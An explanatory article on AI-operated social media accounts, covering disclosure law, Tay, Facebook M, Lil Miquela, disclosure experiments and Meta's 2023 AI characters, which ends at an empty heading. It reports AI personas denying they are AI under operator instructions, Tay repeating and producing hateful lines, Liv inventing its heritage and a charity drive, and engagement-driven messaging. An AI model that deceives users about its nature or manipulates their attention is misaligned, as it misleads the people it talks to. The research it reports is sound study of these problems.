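# AI-Operated Accounts on Social Networks and the Rules They Need

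## What an AI-operated account is and how it works

An AI-operated account is a profile on a social network whose posts, replies or private messages come from an AI system, without a person writing each one. Sometimes the network runs the account, as the Chinese platform Weibo does with a commenting bot called Comment Robert. Other operators include celebrities' business partners, Instagram creators, hobbyists, and people who want to keep it secret. Automated accounts predate the technology behind most current ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts earlier "social bots", which followed scripts and fixed rules, with bots built on large language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can write a new reply to suit a particular post and reader.

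Legal definitions differ on how much automation it takes for an account to count as AI-operated. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a "bot" as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, so the test applies to the account as a whole. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, thought a customer-service account might escape this definition if an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, apply to each message instead. Where humans and an AI share a conversation, people must be told which outputs come from the AI, unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them. The European test works better for shared accounts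 because a business cannot avoid it by having an employee take over partway through a conversation.

### What does not count

A person who posts AI-made pictures still runs the account, because they choose the pictures, write the captions and answer the comments. Instagram labels content and accounts separately, with an "AI info" notice for individual photos and videos and a different label for whole profiles, according to Android Central's *Is it AI?*

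That profile label covers profiles that show an AI-made person, which people easily mistake for AI-operated accounts. Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule* (2026) reports that Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" after complaints from users who had learned late that a face was artificial. The face does not show whether a person or an AI writes the messages. A person may write every message for many of these figures, which marketers call "virtual influencers", and an AI can answer messages under a real person's photograph.

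An assistant that the user opens in its own window is different again. Muse, the assistant from Facebook and Instagram owner Meta, only partly fits this description, because Meta offers it both as a separate app and as a chatbot inside its social apps (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*). Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) note in *Asking Grok* that most assistants on social platforms talk privately with one user, while Grok, the chatbot on X, answers in public threads under its own handle.

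Some social networks are built around AI accounts. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) studies Social.AI, where one human talks to dozens of AI agents, and mentions Chirper, where humans may only watch. The harder problems arise on networks where AI accounts are mixed in with human ones.

### The main kinds

| Kind | Example | Who controls it | Where users meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-run persona | Comment Robert on Weibo | The network's owner | Under their own posts, uninvited |
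| Celebrity-licensed bot | Billie, a 2023 Meta character with Kendall Jenner's face | The company, within its contract with the celebrity | A profile page and private chat |
| Creator's AI double | The AI version of Violet Benson on Instagram | The creator, within Meta's settings | The creator's private messages and story replies |
| User-made character | A cooking teacher that someone builds in Meta's AI Studio | The user who wrote it, within Meta's settings | Chats on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp |
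| Public reply bot | @grok on X | xAI, Grok's developer | Public threads |
| Covert account | Accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran on a Reddit debating forum | Whoever set it up | Comment threads, as an apparent person |

These kinds of account overlap. Comment Robert, for example, is a platform-run persona that behaves much like a reply bot but comments without being called. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it picks posts at random, declares itself artificial, and had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025. Its comments range from warm to surprisingly harsh, and recipients share screenshots of them in a "Robert Victims Alliance" with over 390,000 members.

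Covert accounts use the same technology as other AI-operated accounts but differ in what they hide. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and Wang, 2026) defines social bots as automated accounts designed to mimic humans and influence discussion, which fits covert accounts well but Comment Robert badly. Business accounts are a closely related kind. *Meta offers new AI messaging options for businesses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta opened its paid customer-messaging agents to companies worldwide in June 2026.

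### One reply, step by step

Suppose an Instagram creator has an AI double, and a fan messages her at midnight to ask which camera she uses. The message triggers the AI's reply. Meta's *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024), which announced the tool for making such doubles, describes a dashboard where the creator turns automatic replies on or off and decides who gets them.

On X, a user gets a reply from Grok by tagging @grok, usually beneath somebody else's post, and the answer appears in the thread for anyone to read. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 such requests with their replies from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests came inside existing threads.

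A schedule can also start the process. In 2025 Meta was testing chatbot characters that message users first, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, which cites a Business Insider investigation. The sample character in the training guidelines, "The Maestro of Movie Magic", asks whether the user has found any new favourite soundtracks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the user must have sent at least five messages within 14 days, and the bot may follow up once. Meta set these limits and could change them without changing the character.

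Once something triggers the process, the software gives the model the persona instructions. An AI persona is the name, face, backstory and manner of speaking that an operator tells the system to adopt. Apart from the picture and voice, it is mostly ordinary prose, which engineers call a system prompt. The creator in the example supplies her Instagram posts, topics to avoid and links to share. A hobbyist who builds a character chooses its name, personality, tone and avatar. Meta runs the software, so it can add to or override either person's instructions.

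Grok's website exposed some of its prompts, showing how much a persona depends on them. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes instructions for a romantic anime character, a therapist, and a conspiracy theorist whose task was to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. xAI publishes the @grok bot's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where outsiders can follow the edits. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that xAI added a line requiring independent analysis after Grok 4 had started searching for Elon Musk's views when users asked for its own. An edit like that takes minutes and applies to every later reply, so this is probably the easiest of all the steps to change.

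A language model remembers nothing from one reply to the next, so the software gives it the recent messages and any stored notes about the user each time. In a public thread, the software also adds the post under discussion. The system in *PsyMemBehav* (2026), a study that simulates real people's accounts, uses retrieved memories and the thread to decide whom to answer and whether to reply, quote, repost, like or ignore. On a commercial platform, the owner decides what to store. What users write affects what is stored, and they may not realize who else reads it. Contract workers who reviewed chats with Meta's bots told Business Insider that people shared real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

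The model writes a draft from all of this. The developer controls the training that shapes the model's habits. Meta launched AI Studio on its own Llama 3.1 model, and Weibo trained Comment Robert on Weibo posts so that it writes like Weibo users. The creator with the camera cannot retrain the model. Someone who runs a covert account can pick any available model and, if its weights are public, retrain it.

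A safety filter may then check the draft and block or replace it. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a company can update such a filter quickly without retraining the model, and that a filter can also catch a question like "are you human?" and force an honest answer. But cleverly worded input can get past the filter, and an operator who hosts the whole system can leave it out.

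Finally, the reply goes out under the account's name, picture and badge. The fan sees the answer about the creator's camera with a label saying that an AI wrote it. Meta controls the label, and Makeinfluence's *Meta AI Studio*, a marketing guide, says that creators cannot switch it off. With a covert account, the network controls only publication. The earlier steps happen on the operator's own machines, and the network receives a finished text that looks like any other post.

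### Why a feed or an inbox differs from a chatbot site

People visit a chatbot's website on purpose, and the page makes clear what it is. Gausen and colleagues observe that this context disappears when developers build AI into messaging services and phone lines, where people have always expected a human. Even more of it is lost on a social network, because users there recognise their friends by a few small signals, such as a profile picture, a name, a place in the inbox and perhaps a badge, and an AI-operated account has the same ones. When creators' AI doubles launched, fans reached them through the Message button on the creator's own profile, and a small sparkle icon marked the difference. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* quotes Connor Hayes, a Meta executive, describing the company's plan for AI characters to exist on its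 platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do".

Even an openly artificial account benefits briefly from those signals. Chen and colleagues open their paper with an imagined Weibo user who has few followers and has posted about hoping to win concert tickets. The user gets a notification and is thrilled to have found a like-minded person, then sees that the comment is from Comment Robert.

The European Commission's guidelines waive the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious in context, meaning that an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. A profile picture showing a human counts against a chatbot being obviously an AI, and the guidelines list chatbots embedded in online platforms among the examples that must identify themselves. General awareness that bots exist does not remove the duty, because it does not help a person spot one.

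### The four questions

Any rule for these accounts has to address whether the account discloses that it is AI-operated, who is responsible for it, whose likeness it uses, and what its operator has tuned it to achieve. An account can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

Disclosure means telling people that the account, or the party they are talking to, is an AI. An on-screen label does this, and the platform or the operator is responsible for it. Hidden marks in the content can also help, but someone has to check for them. Gausen and colleagues argue that the model itself should also say it is an AI whenever a user asks an identity query, a direct question about whether the other party is human. They distinguish identity from role. A companion bot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because it can play that role, but it cannot truthfully answer yes to "Are you a human?"

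They then tested six models, putting 20 phrasings of the question under 35 system prompts, ten times each. As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, lowered the rate to below 50% for most of them, and an instruction never to admit to being an AI lowered it to below 1.5% for all. Under hostile instructions, the rate stayed below 25% even when the prompt also said "Always disclose you are AI when asked". The test used single questions in English, and newer models may do better. But almost any operator can edit the persona text, and in these models that was enough to nearly eliminate disclosure.

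EU law divides responsibility for an AI-operated account between the provider, which develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The provider must make an interactive AI identify itself. In the European Commission's reading, an AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts. Deployers have other duties, such as labeling deepfakes, but people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt. For a hobbyist's character, Meta is therefore the only party with duties under these provisions, while a creator who regularly earns money from an account would count as a deployer. A network that only carries other people's AI content is neither provider nor deployer, so the party responsible for a covert account is its operator, who is usually the hardest to find.

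Likeness means the recognisable features of a real person, such as name, face and voice. A persona may have an invented face or use a real person's, with or without permission. In many US states, the right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. A bot that uses a singer's face without consent wrongs the singer even if it discloses that it is an AI.

The aim an account is tuned for is the least visible of the four. Two accounts with the same face, backstory and AI label could have quite different aims, and a user could not tell this from their profiles. Engagement optimisation means training or selecting an AI's behaviour so that users reply more, stay longer or come back more often. It can enter through the model's training, the persona text or the schedule of follow-up messages. The guidelines for Meta's unprompted messages, as Engadget quotes them,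 included "re-engagement and user retention" as an aim alongside value for users. Meta has a financial interest in that aim. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected the company's assistant to make money eventually through advertising or subscriptions, and that in October 2025 Meta took its first large step towards making AI chats part of its advertising business.

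## 2016–2022: Early social bots and the first disclosure rules

Large companies gave AI systems names, ages and social media profiles several years before language models could write convincing replies. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the style of a 19-year-old American girl. Microsoft presented it as "The AI with zero chill", so users knew they were talking to a machine. According to *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology Microsoft published two days later, the company built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to see whether it could repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot with some 40 million users in China, in a very different culture.

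Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for abuse by building filters, running user studies and stress-testing it. On some heated topics, Tay gave only safe stock answers. But Microsoft also expected Tay to improve by talking with the public, which left it exposed to whatever people sent. Twitter users found that Tay would repeat lines on request and fed it racist and sexist ones. Tay also produced some of the worst tweets without being asked to repeat anything. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Microsoft took the account down after 16 hours.

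Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. Twitter already had hostile users in 2016, so the failure to plan for them probably explains more of what went wrong than the attack does. Tay was openly labeled as a bot and its owner was known, but neither of these controlled what it posted. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, about 100 a minute, far more than employees could have read in advance.

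### Facebook's M and the people behind it

Facebook was already trying the opposite arrangement, in which people checked the replies. In August 2015 it had unveiled M, an assistant inside its Messenger app that could book restaurants, buy gifts and deal with cable companies. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the AI drafted a reply, and a contractor sent it if it made sense or wrote a new one if it didn't. Either choice gave the AI an example to learn from.

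Facebook disclosed at launch that people were involved in M, which the head of Messenger, David Marcus, called artificial intelligence "that's trained and supervised by people" (Fortune, 2015). But users could not see whether a person had written a particular message, or how often one did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook’s new personal assistant* reported that the contractors "aren't supposed to behave any differently than, say, a computer would". It emerged only after M closed that people had answered at least 70% of the requests. Most worries about disclosure concern machines that pass as people, but M's users could mistake a person for software, and someone may well tell software things that they would keep from a contractor.

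The human checking also made M too expensive to expand. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported "a few dozen" trainers for a few hundred users, or very roughly one for every ten. At that ratio, Messenger's 700 million users would have needed tens of millions of trainers. Facebook closed the service on 19 January 2018 and kept only a much less capable automatic feature that suggested stickers, polls and similar extras during chats. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) described M suggesting dinner plans while a reporter and a friend were discussing a novel about bloodless corpses.

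### Miquela, an invented person

Miquela Sousa, also known as Lil Miquela, first posted on Instagram a month after Tay's launch. The character is a computer-generated 19-year-old Brazilian-American singer and model, often described as a robot. People at Brud, a Los Angeles startup led by Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou, run the account. The character has advertised for Prada, Calvin Klein and Samsung.

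For about two years the public did not know who ran Miquela's account. One rumour was that the British model Emily Bador did, which she denied, though she acknowledged a physical resemblance. In April 2018, when the account had about a million followers, a second computer-generated character, Bermuda, seemed to hack it and replaced Miquela's photographs with her own. Brud had created both characters and staged the hack.

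The word "robot" described the character's face accurately but obscured the fact that people wrote its words. This became important in December 2019, when the character said in a YouTube video that it had been sexually assaulted. The singer Kehlani called it "ignorantly offensive", and other critics objected to a marketing tool posing as a campaigner for social justice. An AI label would not have answered these critics, who needed to know which people had chosen to tell this story and what those people were selling.

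### California's bot law

Lawmakers meanwhile concentrated on accounts that hide their automation. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 1001* in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *I Am Robot*, called it the first such regulation in the United States. The law applies to any person or company that uses a bot, meaning an almost wholly automated account, to communicate online with someone in California.

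Using an undisclosed bot breaks this law only if the user intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also mean to deceive that person about what the message says, and must be doing so to encourage a commercial purchase or sale or to sway a vote in an election.

Suppose a company uses an AI to write every message on an Instagram account for "Jess", a 24-year-old nurse from Sacramento. Jess asks followers about their day, remembers their exams, and insists she is human when anyone asks. The account is plainly a bot, and the company plainly intends to mislead. Jess's stories about her night shifts are false, so the company is arguably deceiving followers about content too. But even if a lonely follower talks to Jess every night for a year, the company has not broken this law, because Jess sells nothing and never mentions an election.

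The result changes if Jess starts recommending a paid meditation app with invented stories about how it cured her insomnia. The result is less clear if the company earns money from advertisements that followers see between chats. The chats keep people on the app but do not obviously encourage anyone to buy a particular thing, so a court would have to stretch the law's wording to cover them. The law also does not seem to cover an account that argues about immigration when no vote is coming up.

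A company can avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot. The notice must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" the people who deal with the bot, but the law does not prescribe its wording, position or timing. A line in Jess's profile might not reach somebody who sees only a reply in a thread, and the statute does not specify whether a profile notice is enough.

Instagram would have no duty to find, label or remove Jess. The law puts the obligation on whoever uses the bot, and a separate clause says it imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms. It defines a platform as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users, and uses the term only in that exemption. The exemption makes the law hard to apply to covert accounts, because the network is usually better placed than anyone else to notice them. The law is less clear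 about a network that runs its own persona. It probably makes the network responsible for its own bots, because its definition of a "person" who may use a bot includes corporations, and the exemption's examples, web hosts and internet service providers, suggest that it protects companies for carrying other people's bots.

The law would have done little about the three accounts above if it had been in force earlier. Tay disclosed what it was. People sent M's messages and wrote Miquela's posts, so neither was a bot under the definition, even though Miquela advertised clothes and M bought things for its users. In 2025 the Legislature considered a broader bill, California's *AB 410* (2025), which would have covered automated applications as well as accounts if a reasonable person could take them for human, but it stalled in committee that August. Newer laws, including the EU's, require an AI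 to identify itself even when no one is selling or campaigning.

### What it costs a bot to disclose

In May 2018, while California's bill was pending, Google introduced Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked tables and appointments and said "um" and "ah" like a person. Critics called it deceitful, and Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. By then, two research teams were measuring the drawbacks of such disclosure.

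For *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 698 people in the US and Canada to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two players who cooperate do better than two who defect, but each can gain in that round by defecting, whatever the other does. The game lasted at least 50 rounds, so players could reward a cooperative partner and punish a selfish one.

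The researchers varied whether participants played against a human or a bot and, separately, what they told participants about their partner. Of the 350 participants who played against another human, they told 170 the truth and 180 that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played against a bot, they told 188 the truth and 160 that their partner was human. Because some human partners were labeled as bots, the researchers could distinguish a dislike of bots from a reaction to how bots play. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

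Participants cooperated in 46% of their choices with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, and this lasted through all 50 rounds. Labelling a bot as a bot reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points. Bots that passed as human did better than actual humans, while bots identified as such did worse and drew level late in the game only because cooperation between humans had declined. The bots' algorithm made things worse because it learned to expect less from partners who defected and was then less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Another 190 participants were told that people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human, but they behaved essentially as if they had not been told.

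The second team, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice bot. Leeuwis describes the experiment in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* A financial company in Asia was offering loan renewals, with a promotion that expired in 24 hours, to borrowers with good credit who had made 11 of their 12 monthly payments. The company's best callers phoned one group of customers, and its worst callers phoned another. The bot called the other four groups. It disclosed that it was a bot to one group at the start, to another at the end of the conversation, to a third after the customer had decided, and never to the fourth. When it did not disclose this, 97% of customers did not notice that they were talking to a machine.

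The undisclosed bot sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut its purchase rate by more than 79.7%, to about the level of the inexperienced workers. More than 56% of customers hung up when they heard the disclosure, but sales remained low even after the researchers corrected for the hang-ups. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same sales script. When the bot disclosed its identity after the customer had decided, it sold almost as well as the proficient workers.

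Both teams therefore found that an operator who discloses a bot makes it less useful. In the game, players who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more, so suspicion of the label probably cost the participants money too. In the sales calls, the loss fell on the lender, while a borrower who hangs up on a 24-hour loan offer may be no worse off, or even better off.

The incentive to hide the bot is the same in either case. Leeuwis, writing for marketers, advised them to reveal it only after the customer decides. A company that discloses voluntarily will lose business to a rival that does not, which is a good argument for requiring every company to disclose. California's law aims at sales, where Luo's team found a very large incentive to hide the bot. But the law applies only when a seller deceives people about both the caller and the content of the message, so a seller whose offer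 is genuine could argue that it deceived them only about the caller.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues considered whether people might accept being deceived for better results. A bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. They compared this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but conceded that the screen also makes auditions fairer, while a hidden bot may undermine dignity and respect. Responding to the study in Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt preferred a default "right to know in most situations", or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. That is a better starting point for social networks, because someone who has confided in Jess for a year has more at stake than ten points of cooperation in a game.

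### Whether the cost is still as high

Both experiments used bots far more limited than a current AI persona. One only made moves in a game, and the other worked through a highly structured sales call. Neither team studied relationships that last for months, or how people feel when they find out late that they were dealing with a bot. The 80% figure probably overstates how much disclosure would reduce sales today, because Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with prior experience of AI, and many more people have such experience now.

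*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2025) found a much smaller loss in a later field experiment, in which a voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure at the start of the call lowered the chance of a response by around 11%. The drivers already used the platform and were hearing about possible work, which is more welcome than a loan offer, so the gap between 80% and 11% does not measure how far attitudes have changed. In some settings the effect may reverse. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, a working paper on social media advertising, found that consumers responded better when told that ChatGPT had helped with an advertisement, though reading an advertisement differs from talking to a bot.

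Xu and colleagues also gave some of their bots interjections and filler words, much like Duplex's. These raised the chance of a response by over 5.6% and made conversations about 25% longer. They still improved results when the bot disclosed its identity. An operator can therefore obey a disclosure rule and recover some of the lost business by making the bot sound more human. A rule like California's, which requires only disclosure, does not discourage this.

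## 2023 to January 2025: Meta's AI characters, from launch to removal

Meta's first AI characters combined an invented life, like Miquela's, with automatic replies, like Tay's. The company announced 28 of them in September 2023 at Connect, its annual developer conference, alongside a general assistant called Meta AI. People in the United States could message the characters on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

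About half of the characters had a celebrity's face under another name. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lists 14 of these. Kendall Jenner appeared as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion", Tom Brady as Bru, who argued about sport, and Paris Hilton as Amber, a detective. The rest were made up. Liv was a mother of two, Grandpa Brian a retired textile businessman, and Carter a dating coach. Nover's *Meta wants AI users* also mentions Becca, who posted about dogs, and an alien named Alvin.

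Each character had a public profile, which showed AI-made pictures with captions, and a private chat, where a language model wrote the character's replies. Meta told users that these conversations would help it improve its models.

The profiles disclosed that they were artificial. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) reported that Liv's profile had a label reading "AI managed by Meta" and a small watermark on every picture. But Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Profiles Are Already Polluting Instagram and Facebook With Slop* noted that the accounts also had blue check marks, which usually mean that an account belongs to the person or business it names. The badge was accurate in the sense that Meta owned Liv, but it was an odd choice for a fictional person's profile.

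### What the celebrities had agreed to

Meta bought the right to use the celebrities' likenesses for two years. It reportedly paid one of them as much as $5 million for six hours in a studio (Business Insider, *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year*, 2024). The company compared the celebrities to actors playing roles in a film, but Fortune (2023) cautioned that younger users might not distinguish the celebrities from the characters.

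The new names did not protect the celebrities' business interests either. Within a week of the launch, Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady* that the bots were insulting products and brands that the celebrities worked with. Jenner and Brady had consented to the use of their faces, but unlike film actors, who read the script first, they could not approve what a model would later write in millions of possible conversations.

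### A small audience

None of the celebrity characters gained a large following compared with the celebrities' own accounts, and the invented characters did no better. PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* shows Liv's Instagram profile with 1,390 followers. Gizmodo found a post by Carter about road trips that had 13 likes and 2 comments on Instagram. The same post had 192 likes and 112 comments on Facebook, but many comments on the characters' Facebook posts were spam or phishing attempts. These figures don't include private chats, which may have been busier.

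The profiles gradually stopped posting. 404 Media reported that none of the surviving ones had posted since April 2024, but Gizmodo dates Carter's road-trip post to 25 June of that year. Users could still chat with the characters after the posts stopped.

### Snapchat's My AI

Snap had introduced a chatbot to Snapchat much more forcefully earlier in 2023. My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, opened to paying subscribers in February and to everyone in April. Snap pinned it to the top of each user's chat list, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it. Users responded with bad reviews. TechCrunch, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that about three-quarters of Snapchat's US App Store reviews in one week that April gave it one star, up from 35% in the first quarter.

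Even so, more than 150 million people had sent My AI over 10 billion messages by June, according to Snap. A company that looks only at usage would call this a success, but the reviews suggest that many people wanted My AI removed. Some of the gap between My AI's audience and Liv's 1,390 followers must come from My AI's usefulness as a general assistant, but its position in the app probably mattered more, because users didn't have to look for it.

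My AI also unsettled people, even though its name made clear that it was an AI. In August 2023 it posted a one-second video that seemed to show a wall and a ceiling, then stopped answering messages. Snap blamed a temporary outage. In October the UK's privacy regulator issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, after Snap carried out a fuller assessment.

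### July 2024: Meta hands the writing to its users

Meta took down the celebrity characters' pages at the end of July 2024, ten months after the launch and more than a year before the contracts ran out. The Information first reported the removal in *Meta Scraps Celebrity AI Chatbots That Fell Flat With Users*. Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots* quotes that article's finding that a promised second group, with the adventurer Bear Grylls and the snowboarder Chloe Kim, never appeared. Siegler thought the bots were fun "for about five seconds", partly because users knew they were not talking to the actual celebrities.

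That same week, Meta opened AI Studio in the United States. Anyone there could create a character and keep it private, share it with friends and followers, or make it public. Examples in Meta (2024) included a chef's guide to local dining customs, a photographer's adviser on lenses, and a dog that offers encouragement. Instagram creators could also build AI versions of themselves to answer their fans.

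Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued at the 2023 launch that people would want many different AIs instead of a single one. AI Studio kept that idea but let creators supply the personas. Meta had chosen Billie's character and paid to use Jenner's face, whereas an AI Studio creator supplies both, and Siegler pointed out that Meta doesn't have to pay. This also makes it less clear who is responsible if a user's character gives cruel advice, since the user wrote the persona and Meta's model generated the advice.

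By the end of 2024, people had made hundreds of thousands of characters, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to flood social media with AI-generated users and content* (2025) reported that the vast majority were private. Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters in AI Studio in August 2026, though existing ones stayed active.

The profiles of Liv, Grandpa Brian and several other invented characters stayed up for another five months after the July 2024 closure, with working chats and almost no visitors.

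### The backlash, day by day

On Friday, 27 December 2024, the Financial Times published an interview with Connor Hayes, Meta's vice-president of product for generative AI. Hayes expected AI characters to have "bios and profile pictures" and to make and share posts. Slashdot's *Meta Envisages Social Media Filled With AI-Generated Users* (2024) also quotes him as saying that a priority for the next two years was to make the apps "more entertaining and engaging". Zuckerberg had already told investors in October that AI-generated content was coming to people's feeds, as Hays (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*. The interview was about characters with profiles, which are easier to picture than AI-generated content in general.

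Criticism grew between 28 December and 2 January. The technology site Futurism published a critical article on 28 December, according to Know Your Meme's *Meta AI-Generated Users Controversy*. Users then went looking for the profiles Hayes had described and found the ones from 2023 instead. Many assumed that Meta had already begun to carry out its plan.

On Friday, 3 January 2025, Karen Attiah, a columnist at The Washington Post, opened a private chat with Liv and posted the exchange live on the social network Bluesky. Other users posted their own chats, and Attiah compared them. 404 Media reported the same day that the profiles were old and had failed. Less than an hour into Attiah's conversation, Liv's profile went blank. The chat still worked, and Attiah told NPR (*Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*, 2025) that the bot attributed its deletion to her criticism. By then,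 Meta was also removing the other characters.

Meta had launched the profiles 15 months earlier and announced no product in the Financial Times interview. The claim that the profiles were new is one of two mistakes from that week that still circulate.

Meta deleted only some of its 28 characters in January 2025, although Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reported that Liv had disappeared "along with the profiles of 27 other AI personas". The celebrity characters had gone in July 2024, as Katsha (2025) explains in *Meta Deletes AI Characters After Backlash Over Racist Profiles*, and 404 Media found that Meta had deleted many of the others before the backlash. Meta gave no count of the January removals, but the number was probably close to the 11 characters that 404 Media catalogued, according to PC Gamer's *Meta wants AI characters to fill up Facebook and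 Instagram*.

Users ignored these characters for more than a year and became angry only after an executive described a future full of them. This order of events suggests that they were objecting mostly to the plan, of which Liv was an example.

### Four different complaints

Critics complained most loudly about the characters' invented minority identities. Liv's profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Attiah writes in The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025) that the bot opened with "spill the tea" and brought up Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, fried chicken and collard greens when she asked about its African American heritage. She called this digital blackface, a term for non-Black people's use of Black speech, images and stereotypes online.

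Novelists often invent characters of other races, but Attiah argued that Liv was different because a character in a book or film has a consistent story, while Liv changed to suit whoever was talking to it. The bot told her that it was half Black and half white. It told the journalist Parker Molloy that it had grown up in an Italian American home, and told others that it was Ethiopian Italian. Readers can also judge a novel as a whole and criticise its author, but Liv's conversations were private, and no author had read its lines before the user did. Attiah worried that someone struggling with their own identity might grow attached to such a bot. When NPR asked whether such personas should at least be diverse, she said she would prefer humans.

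Liv already had a label, so labeling could not have met this complaint. Meta could have avoided it by giving the character no race or sexuality, or by writing its family history into the persona and testing the model's answers about it. Neither would have satisfied Attiah, but writing and testing a family history would at least have kept Liv's ancestry the same for every user.

Instagram users also complained that they could not block, restrict or report the characters. Gizmodo found that blocking worked on Facebook but not on Instagram, which fits Meta's explanation that this was a bug. The bug did little harm that week, since the profiles had stopped posting and people were opening the chats themselves. It would matter a great deal on the kind of network Hayes described, where such accounts post every day. Snapchat users had also complained that they had no way to refuse contact from My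 AI, but in that case Snap had deliberately limited who could remove the chatbot and charged for it.

Others did not want the posts. Liv's pictures showed children with misshapen hands, and Brian's showed elderly people whose faces ran together. 404 Media compared the profiles to the AI-made spam that had already spread across Facebook. Liv's post about leading a coat drive is worse because it reported a charitable act that never happened, whereas ugly pictures are a matter of taste and users can scroll past them. The watermark labeled the picture as AI-made but did not indicate that the coat drive was fictional.

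The last complaint was about motive. Pixel Envy's *Meta Envisages Social Media Filled With A.I.-Generated Users* quotes the Financial Times as writing that Meta was looking to AI "to drive engagement with its 3bn users", and Hayes's words about engaging apps support that. Attiah suspected that the bot tried to provoke her because anger keeps people talking. Meta certainly hoped the characters would hold people's attention, but nothing published that week settles whether it had trained or selected them to do so. If it had, Carter's 13 likes suggest that the training worked badly.

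### Meta's replies

Meta's spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, gave most news outlets the same short statement. She said there was "confusion" because the interview had described a vision rather than announcing a product. She also said that the accounts came from a 2023 test, and that Meta had found the bug that stopped people from blocking them and was "removing those accounts to fix the issue".

The first two points are true, but the third, the broken block button, is hard to accept as the whole reason for removing the accounts. Removing an account does make blocking it unnecessary, but companies normally repair a broken button. Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong* remarked that Meta had chosen to end the experiment instead. The timing suggests that embarrassment mattered at least as much as the button.

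Meta also told Engadget that the accounts "were managed by humans", but did not explain what this meant. Employees may have chosen and published the posts while the model handled the chats alone, which would make Liv's public page closer to Miquela's than it looked. The label "AI managed by Meta" could apply whether or not employees chose the posts. A reader of the coat-drive post could not tell whether a model had produced it unsupervised or an employee had approved it, and approval by an employee would be more damning.

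Meta did not address the complaint about race. It did not respond to NPR, and Attiah had not heard from the company directly when she gave her interview.

### The "confessions"

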